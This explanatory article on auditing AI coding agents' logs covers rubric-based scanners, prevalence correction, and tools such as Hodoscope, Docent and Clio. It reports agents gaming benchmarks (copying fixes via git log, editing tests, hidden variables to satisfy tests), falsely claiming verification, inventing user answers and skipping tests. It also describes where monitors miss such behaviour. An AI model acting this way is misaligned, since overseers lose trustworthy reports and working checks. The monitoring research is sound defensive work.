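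METR's scanners rarely gave scores between the two ends of a 0-to-10 scale, so the scale added little to a yes-or-no answer. Transluce asked separate yes-or-no questions about whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe.

In one of its examples, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce labels this as overselling, but as a close call and not severe, because the user could check the link at a glance. In another example, which Transluce labels severe, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

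**Conditions that exclude near misses.** Kirgis and colleagues wanted to count airline agents that gave in to a customer's pressure. Their rubric requires a clear policy against the request, a customer who pushes for an exception, and an agent that then grants it. An agent that cancels the wrong booking by mistake also breaks the policy, but the rubric excludes it, so the count doesn't mix mistakes with concessions to pressure.

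According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its scanners kept flagging legitimate solutions to security challenges as cheating. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. They also struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI added the score. The coding company has no intended solution for a new bug, but it can supply the developer's request, its own rules and the final test result as context.

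CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models each read the transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5, so scores of 8, 7 and 1 would count and scores of 8, 4 and 1 would not. Cases where the models disagreed also helped CAISI find unclear rules in its rubric. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that all three models make. Including models from different developers therefore helps, particularly as models sometimes favour their own outputs.

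**Cited passages.** Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner explain its answer before giving a verdict and cite the messages it relied on. A reviewer can then go straight to those messages instead of reading the whole transcript.

CAISI started with scanners that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and narrowed them after reading the results. This order makes sense because a reviewer sees every false alarm but not the cases the scanner missed. Transluce later used a second model to write the best argument that the behaviour was absent in each severe case and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. This check can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases.

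### Checking the scanner against people

Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on runs that nobody used to write it. A rubric adjusted to fit 100 runs will look better on those runs than on new ones, which is the same reason Tukey separated exploration from confirmation. People should label the test runs without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a test command ran. For judgements such as whether a message is misleading, Dubois and colleagues advise using several people, because people will often disagree.

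The test set needs many runs with the behaviour, and a random sample will contain too few if the behaviour is rare. If the set contains 50 such runs and the scanner finds 45, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. They also point out that changing the model requires a new validation, since another model may apply the same rubric differently.

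### Correcting the count

Suppose the scanner flags 800 of the coding company's 40,000 runs, or 2%, as cases where the AI claimed to have done a check that never happened. This 2% isn't the prevalence, because some flags are false alarms and the scanner misses some real cases.

The correction needs two error rates from the test set. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the scanner caught and other runs that it flagged by mistake:

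flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Collecting the terms with prevalence gives

flagged = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the prevalence is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the specificity.

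| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Runs per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1.7% | 670 |
| 0.990 | 1.1% | 450 |
| 0.985 | 0.6% | 230 |
| 0.980 | 0% | 0 |

Sensitivity matters much less here, because almost all runs lack the behaviour and even a tiny error rate among them produces hundreds of false alarms. If sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate of 1.1% would rise only to 1.3%.

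If the specificity were below 0.98, the formula would give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). When it labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the researchers set the estimate to zero. False alarms alone could explain the flags in such a case, so a zero isn't evidence that the behaviour never happens.

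### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The test set is small, so the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected prevalence. Writing p for the flagged share, π for the prevalence, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

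where n is the number of scanned runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled runs without and with the behaviour.

With 40,000 scanned runs, the first term is negligible. If people have labelled 200 runs without the behaviour and 50 with it, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.5%, after the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, so the company would hardly know more than before. If people label 2,000 runs without the behaviour instead of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the labelling, which in this example is about 15 runs without the behaviour for every run with it.

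Reading 2,050 runs at 15 minutes each takes more than 500 hours. If people read 2,050 random runs and counted the cases, they would get an equally precise estimate without a scanner. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. For every model, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the model. A scanner becomes worthwhile when the company can reuse the scanner's error rates month after month, and it also points to individual cases.

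For a single month, checking the flags takes less time. If the auditor reads 100 of the 800 flagged runs and finds the behaviour in 50, about 400 of the flagged runs contain it, with a 95% interval of roughly 320 to 480. This takes 25 hours and shows that at least about 1% of all runs contain the behaviour. The auditor has to repeat the check each month, because the share of flags that are correct changes with the behaviour's prevalence.

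This leaves the cases that the scanner missed. If the auditor reads 200 random unflagged runs and finds none, as many as 1.5% of the other unflagged runs, or more than 500, could still contain the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broader scanner to find rare cases. The company could flag every message that claims any kind of check, whether or not the claim looks false, and sample from the runs that only this broader scanner flagged. Real cases should be more common there than among all unflagged runs.

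The intervals above also depend on runs being independent, which they often aren't. In Transluce's study of real coding sessions, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened monitoring. The study of scientific reviews handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. The coding company could resample developers in the same way, drawing them at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the prevalence from their runs. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results would form the interval.

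### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, as long as the scanner's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An update to the agent can change them.

Suppose version 2.4 of the coding agent makes false claims as often as version 2.3, in 1.1% of runs, but writes longer and more confident messages. If this lowers the scanner's specificity from 0.99 to 0.98, the flagged share rises from 2% to 3%. An auditor who corrected the new share with the old error rates would get 2.2% and conclude that false claims had doubled.

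Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. How well a grader performed depended on which model had written the answers. Fiedler measures this performance as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

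In Fiedler's simulations, a correction with shared error rates could be worse than no correction. The formula divides by the same measure of quality, so a weak grader magnifies any mismatch in those rates. The coding company should therefore label some runs from each version before comparing the versions. If the scanner's quality clearly differs between versions, each version needs its own correction.

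### The faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues' study of τ-Bench Airline shows how a rubric can change the meaning of a score. They developed their rubric from tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often, since a capable agent's correct response may be marked as a failure if the answer key is wrong. A model then read the policy, the transcript and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent had really made a mistake. Afterwards, the researchers checked every task themselves.

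The 25 faulty tasks, half of the benchmark, fall into three groups. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average rate of five successes in five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only about 1.6% on those tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half. Faults probably explain much of the gap, since no agent can reliably satisfy a wrong answer key. But the faulty tasks may also be harder than the rest. The search for faults began with tasks that had very low success rates, and the rubric covers only failed runs, so a task that agents always passed could not count as faulty. Repairing the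 25 tasks and running the agents again would separate the two explanations.

### Models judging models

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to using models to read logs. If models are too unreliable to trust without checking their logs, then the model that scans the logs may also need to be evaluated, and so may whatever evaluates it. Reading long transcripts with the best models is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs.

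They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still read transcripts competently. On cost, they argue that the scanner reads each transcript only a few times while the rubric is being refined, and that studying a few logs closely reveals more than running extra tests.

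Their data partly support the first reply. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks for faults, and the two human teams agreed on 41. Sonnet 4.5 also agreed with the Amazon team on 41, so by this measure it did as well as another group of experts, but GPT-5 agreed on only 35. Both models flagged many tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, which is why the models' precision was low.

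Checking scanners against human labels ends the regress in practice, but human labels are imperfect. Two teams of specialists disagreed about nearly one task in five, even with a written policy. Some of the scanner's apparent errors will therefore be cases on which people would also disagree. The coding company can reduce the number of these cases by deciding in advance whether "You're safe to merge" counts as a claim that the tests ran, and writing the answer into the rubric.

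## Finding behaviour nobody thought to look for

A rubric or a query finds only what its author has named, and a model that reads the logs doesn't reliably notice the rest. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Some of its test environments accidentally contained later versions of the code. An agent could run `git log`, which lists the changes made to a project, and copy the official fix. Zhong and colleagues showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything looked suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem immediately once they had described the exploit.

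The model's first answer was understandable, because developers run `git log` all the time. The command becomes suspicious when one agent uses it far more than others do on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, to look for such differences. It picks out behaviours for a person to review without using a list of known faults, an approach they call unsupervised monitoring. The person, not the tool, decides whether an action is misbehaviour.

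### From actions to a map

Hodoscope splits each run into single actions and has a language model summarise each in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by the likely purpose. The summaries must leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, because otherwise the actions would group by project instead of by behaviour. They must also mention when an action failed.

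An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hodoscope's default model produces 3,072 numbers per summary. Two are enough to show the idea:

| Summary | Vector |
|---|---|
| Ran the test suite | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Executed the unit tests | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Deleted a folder | (−0.6, 0.8) |

For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity, a common measure of likeness, multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The first two summaries score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, although they share almost no words. The first and third score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

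People can't visualise 3,072 dimensions, so a method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map designed to keep close neighbours together. Distances between far-apart clusters mean little, so a reviewer can use the map to find clusters but not to measure how different they are.

The last step compares groups of runs, such as runs by different models. For each group g, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill every part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

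difference(g, p) = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p.

Suppose the coding company compares version 2.4 of its agent with versions 2.2 and 2.3. One small region of the map contains the agent's searches of old code changes. This region holds 3% of version 2.4's actions, 0.5% of version 2.3's and 0.3% of version 2.2's. The two earlier versions average 0.4%, so the difference is 2.6 percentage points and the region shows up red. All three versions run the test suite about equally often, so the region for test runs stays pale.

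The reviewer clicks on points in the red regions and reads the original commands. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the most distinctive action, then prioritises actions that are both distinctive and far from those already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't read the same thing repeatedly.

### The answers in Commit0's history

Hodoscope's main discovery concerns Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite a real software project after most of its code has been removed. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and saw that a cluster of commands for browsing the project's history was distinctive of one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. When they opened a few of these commands, they found the agent locating the original code and copying it. A strict rule later matched 163 of the model's 940 actions.

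Commit0's setup had copied each project with its full history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix, which was to copy the projects without their history, and gives the results for five models.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
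| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the flaw had inflated all five scores. The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost most of its score and took almost four times as long, but weaker for the others. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, so the test probably has 16 tasks, and a drop of 12.5 points is two tasks. A model might lose two tasks by chance when it repeats the test. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the repair, which doesn't fit the explanation. Searching the old transcripts for copied code would settle whether the flaw had inflated the other scores.

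The researchers also rediscovered two known problems, the `git log` exploit on SWE-bench and cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. They compared GPT-5's actions on the ImpossibleBench tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions and found several separate clusters. In one, the agent edited the tests, which the coding company's queries already look for. In another, it added hidden variables to the program to make it give the odd result a particular test expected. The company's queries would miss this because the agent never edits a test.

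### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They repeated the test ten times on random halves of the data, and the table gives the averages.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
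| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random actions | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The tool reportedly required 6 to 23 times less reading than reviewing actions at random. A reviewer reading at random finds a behaviour that makes up a share s of all actions after about 1/s of them. The misbehaviour made up 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3% of actions in the three tests, so a random search would take about 6, 89 and 30 actions. On Commit0, where the misbehaviour was most common, the tool saved the reviewer from reading five actions. It saved far more reading on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest, and this was also the only test in which comparing groups made much difference.

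These figures apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine and recognises misbehaviour on sight. A reviewer who didn't know the group could read the first four actions of each of the 15 models on Commit0, which would still be only 60 actions. Recognising `git log` as cheating, however, takes some knowledge of how the benchmark works.

The summaries account for most of the cost. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so the coding company's 1.2 million tool calls would cost around $3,500 a month at the same rate. Using the cheaper models in the table or processing only a sample of runs would reduce this.

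The company can add a newly discovered behaviour to a scanner's rubric, but adding examples doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave four models a prompt for detecting cheating on ImpossibleBench, with and without six examples found through Hodoscope. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the examples raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 36% to 44% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks. The company should therefore retest a scanner after adding examples.

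### What to compare, and what the comparison misses

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare. According to its documentation, any recorded field can define them, such as the model, the task or the score. The coding company could compare agent versions, or compare changes that developers kept with changes they later reversed.

A suitable comparison is harder to find in a deployment than on a benchmark, where every model gets the same tasks. Suppose the billing team starts moving its database in the week that version 2.4 arrives. Database commands will then look distinctive of version 2.4, even though they increased because of the developers' requests rather than a change in the agent. Comparing runs of the same task type in the same repositories reduces the problem. The fixed tasks that the company repeats every night avoid it, but they cover much less of what the agent does.

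The comparison can't reveal a behaviour that is equally common in every group. The coding agent skips failing tests in 20% of its runs, and if every version does so at the same rate, the region stays pale. Comparing it with another provider's agent might reveal this, if that agent did the same tasks without skipping tests. Very rare behaviour is also hard to find, because an action that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster.

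The summaries also hide some things. They omit file names, so opening a private key and opening a source file may both appear as "read a file". Counting rare file paths would catch the private key. The summaries can also hide misbehaviour that is spread over several actions. For example, the shop's refund agent issued two refunds of €70, each of which was ordinary by itself.

### Clustering the answers to a broad question

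Docent can find patterns that span a whole transcript because a language model reads each transcript before the software clusters anything. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original search and clustering method. The user asks a question, and a language model writes a short description of how each transcript matches it. A large model then proposes groups for these descriptions, a smaller model assigns each description to a group, and the software adjusts the groups so that they overlap little and leave few descriptions out.

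Zhong and colleagues count Docent as supervised because the user must have something in mind. But the question can be very broad, so Docent can find behaviour that people are unlikely to write a rubric for. Meng and colleagues asked whether an agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to its task. Docent found ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck on a security puzzle and began to write gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts".

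Clustering was more useful for explaining failures on InterCode, a set of security puzzles in which the agent has to recover hidden text. GPT-4o attempted 79 puzzles five times each and solved 68.6% of them on average. Meng and colleagues had Docent cluster the reasons the agent got stuck and saw that it often called programs that weren't installed. They clustered the missing programs, installed 14 packages and reran the test, and the solve rate rose to 78%.

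In its short summary, Transluce attributes the gain to the packages alone, but the full account shows that the researchers also switched on network access. At least one puzzle requires the agent to download a file, so part of the gain probably came from network access. Separating the two effects would require a run with only one of the changes.

The agent had still not solved eleven of the puzzles. The researchers found by hand that four were broken, for example because an internet address had changed owner since the puzzle's author wrote down the answer. They got the agent through five of the other seven with small interventions, such as a reminder to look at a file named "hidden". An auditor who saw only the original score would have attributed all eleven failures to the model.

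Meng and colleagues admit that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, so the size of a cluster is not a measurement.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to analyse agent behaviour without starting from a user's question. It uses grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label passages of text, group the labels into categories and work out how the categories relate, until further reading adds nothing new. Several AI agents applied this method to six collections of runs. Their categories covered 73–91% of the failure types that people had identified in the same collections, and included some that those people had missed. An auditor could use such a list as a first draft, but it may lack more than a quarter of the failure types a careful reader would find.

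### Clustering conversations without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic had already used to cluster its own users' conversations. The system uses a model to extract features of each conversation, such as its topic, and converts one of these features into a vector. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps. A model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes to thousands of narrow ones.

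Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to test Clio. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so 94% is probably an upper limit.

Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model omits private details from each conversation's summary, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the model omits private details from the cluster descriptions, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final output. Later papers examine such protections more critically. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests summaries of conversation clusters for leaks.

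The minimum cluster size is a problem for auditors. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example, and with that minimum the coding company would never see a behaviour that formed a cluster of 49 runs. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops both the minimum and the final check, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

Anthropic used Clio to find a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer, because it didn't expect to foresee every risk.

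Clustering can also help an auditor find faults in its scanners. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with a separate model's rating of how worrying the cluster was. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). The disagreements pointed to faults in the classifiers, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and missed translations of sexually explicit text. The coding company could cluster its runs and look for groups where its scanner and a second model disagree.

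Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't show that a behaviour is absent, and that it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case.

### Model-assisted hunts

The closest method in security is the model-assisted hunt, described in Fetterman's *Model-Assisted Threat Hunting (M-ATH) with the PEAK Framework*. A hunter needs known examples to model malicious activity, much as a scanner needs a rubric, but one who models normal activity can find something new by looking at whatever doesn't fit. The model can use the fields of a security log directly, but an agent's text has to be processed first, for example by summarising it as Hodoscope does.

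Zhong and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, a standard method of finding outliers, on those summaries. They clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. The first misbehaviour appeared at position 4 on Commit0, 20 on ImpossibleBench and 87 on SWE-bench, although the researchers had chosen the settings knowing the right answers. On SWE-bench, reading actions at random found misbehaviour sooner. The outlier method ranks a one-off oddity as highly as repeated behaviour, and one-off oddities are common. Hodoscope favours regions where one group is dense and the others are sparse. This suits AI agents, whose faults tend to repeat, but a threat hunter looking for one strange login may prefer the outlier method.

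### False patterns

People who search data for anything interesting will find patterns that are due to chance. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often this happens. They generated artificial data about shopping and sleep, so they knew which relationships were real. Participants explored the data with a charting tool and noted anything they considered reliable. More than 60% of these findings were false.

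According to *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a university lecture about the study, participants reported an average of 5.5 findings each. The researchers used video, eye tracking and interviews to work out that each participant had made about 22 further comparisons without reporting them, probably because nothing looked interesting. A chart that someone looks at and ignores still counts as a comparison, because the person would have reported it if it had looked striking.

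The 60% figure probably doesn't apply directly to an audit. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that participants in the study behind it had no reason to be cautious and that its charts didn't show how uncertain the averages were. In their own experiment, 180 people looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time and decided which sales regions were profitable, based on 20 of each region's 200 shops. Participants gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for wrongly calling one profitable.

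People who saw uncertainty ranges or curves made fewer false discoveries than a statistical test that ignored the number of comparisons, while people who saw only the individual data points made more than the test. None of the three groups kept the share of false discoveries below the 25% that the points system rewarded. Hodoscope's map looks more like the charts of individual data points, since it shows where groups differ but not how easily chance could produce the difference. Zhong and colleagues say it is not a statistical test.

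It is also hard to tell how many comparisons such a map contains. *Toward sustainable insights, or why polygamy is bad for you* (2017) warns that users can't work out the expected share of false discoveries unless a tool shows how many relationships it tested.

Suppose the coding company sorts its agent's actions into 40 clusters and compares how common each one is in five ways: between versions, task types, weekdays and weekends, experienced and new developers, and large and small repositories. That makes 200 comparisons. If none of the differences is real, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 will still be significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance that none will be significant is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000.

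The problem remains even when some of the differences are real. If 10 of the 200 are real and the test detects 80% of those, the auditor can expect 8 real differences and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the list is wrong.

### Correcting the threshold

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. With 200 comparisons, a difference counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery to at most 5%, but it also discards many real differences.

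The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%, which suits an auditor who can afford to follow up a few false leads. It sorts the p-values from the smallest and compares the first with 0.00025, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor keeps everything down to the last p-value that passes. Suppose these are the five smallest:

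| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.00060 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

Bonferroni keeps the first two differences. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four, provided that no later p-value passes.

Both methods require the auditor to count every comparison, including the ones that looked uninteresting. Garg and Wang report that in a study by Zgraggen and colleagues, testing participants' findings on the same data reduced the share that were false to 11%. Correcting for all the comparisons participants had made reduced it to 6%, and testing the findings on new data reduced it to 4.6%. The last two worked about equally well, but the researchers needed eye tracking to count the comparisons. Someone clicking around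 a map can get new data much more easily than they can count their comparisons.

### Discovering in one half and confirming in the other

The coding company can set aside unseen data for testing by dividing its 40,000 runs in two before anyone looks at them. The auditor explores one half freely and writes down a few specific claims, such as "version 2.4 searches old code changes in more bug-fix runs than version 2.3". The auditor looks at the other half only after that, to test these claims.

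Suppose the first half yields 12 differences, of which 10 are false. The auditor makes 12 comparisons in the second half, so the threshold is 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. An average of 10 × 0.004 = 0.04 false differences will survive. The threshold is about 17 times higher than it would be for 200 comparisons, which makes real differences easier to confirm and partly makes up for testing on only half the data.

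All of a developer's runs should go into the same half, and whole teams should stay together if they share repositories and instructions. Suppose one developer has a script that starts the agent 300 times with the same request. If runs were assigned at random, about 150 of these would land in each half, and the second half would appear to confirm a pattern that comes from one script. The test also has to allow for related runs, for example by resampling developers or teams, as with the scanner's error rates.

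Exploring June's logs and confirming patterns in July's is convenient, and it shows whether a pattern lasts. But a pattern that appears in both months may still come from one developer running the same script.

The auditor also has to settle the definition of the behaviour before opening the second half. If the software clusters the second half afresh, the new clusters will have different boundaries, and the auditor may be tempted to pick whichever one resembles the original finding. It is safer to turn the original cluster into a query or rubric and apply that unchanged to the second half.

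The set of sessions used to discover behaviours needn't be as large as the set used to measure them. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from real sessions, set aside 10,000 of 75,076 Claude Code sessions and 10,000 of 177,481 from another agent, OpenClaw, to discover behaviours. A fast model listed possible problems in these sessions, a stronger one grouped them, and people chose recurring types that they could locate in the recorded events. *TraceDance* then built its tests from the remaining sessions. A small discovery set leaves more data for measuring, but a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a set of 10,000.

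## Choosing which cases people review

The coding company's checks now flag more runs than one person can read, and every new scanner adds more. The nightly query for altered tests flags about 90 runs a month, and the scanner for false claims flags 800. At 15 minutes each, these 890 runs take about 222 hours to read, while a full-time employee works 160 hours a month.

SOCs handle the same surplus through triage, sorting alerts so that analysts spend their time on the ones that matter most. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe this work as filtering, prioritising, correlating and contextualising alerts. At the coding company, that would mean discarding obviously mistaken flags, deciding which to read first, grouping those with the same cause, and adding facts such as who owns the repository.

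### What "99% false" means

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in Europe. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often reported security events that hadn't happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who added, "but we still have to look at them". One survey participant found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another found 50 in 200.

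The interviews showed that analysts used "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that didn't occur. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly reports activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. Rules that detect outdated versions of Java, for example, raise many correct alerts at companies that knowingly run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier study found that SOC staff didn't consider false positives a major problem.

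The coding company's query for altered tests produced the same mixture. The agent had changed what a test expected in all 90 flagged runs, so every match was correct, but 58 of the edits were legitimate. To remove these benign triggers, the auditor would need to add context to the query, such as the developer's request, rather than make it more accurate.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre whose SOC has nine members. The centre's monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the total and failed attacks at least 27%, while only 0.01% were related to successful attacks. Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not have been detected from the alerts. The centre runs an unusually open network, so a typical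 company would probably see different proportions.

Failed attacks deserve more attention in an AI audit than in a SOC. Strangers on the internet constantly try passwords, and a SOC learns little from each failure. But when a company's own agent tries to open a file it isn't allowed to read, the attempt is evidence about how the agent behaves, even if the operating system blocks it.

### Rare behaviour and the base rate

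A scanner that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose four of June's 40,000 runs (1 in 10,000) deleted something they shouldn't have, and a scanner for improper deletions has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs.

- Real cases flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- Innocent runs flagged: 39,996 × 0.005 = 200
- Share of flags that are real: 3.6 / 203.6 = 1.8%

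Improving recall hardly helps. Even if the scanner caught all four cases, only 2% of its flags would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share of flags that are real to 15%. For half the flags to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent run in 11,000.

People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to computer security in 2000. It imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only one record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

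Axelsson expected that such a low share would lead staff to ignore every alarm, even when they had time to check them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The deletion scanner is far worse than that, but it may still be worth using. Its 204 flags take 51 hours to read, or about 14 hours for each real case. If the deleted files are a customer's only copy, finding a real case is worth 14 hours of review. The auditor should tell reviewers in advance that only about one flag in 57 will be real, so that they don't assume the scanner is broken after a long run of false alarms.

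### What a second check adds

A second scanner can reread the flagged runs before a person does. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, its mistakes are independent, and a person reviews a case only if both scanners flag it. The second scanner would then wrongly flag 0.5% of the 200 harmless runs, or one, and keep 90% of the 3.6 real cases, or about 3.2. The share of real cases among the runs people review would rise from 1.8% to 76%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

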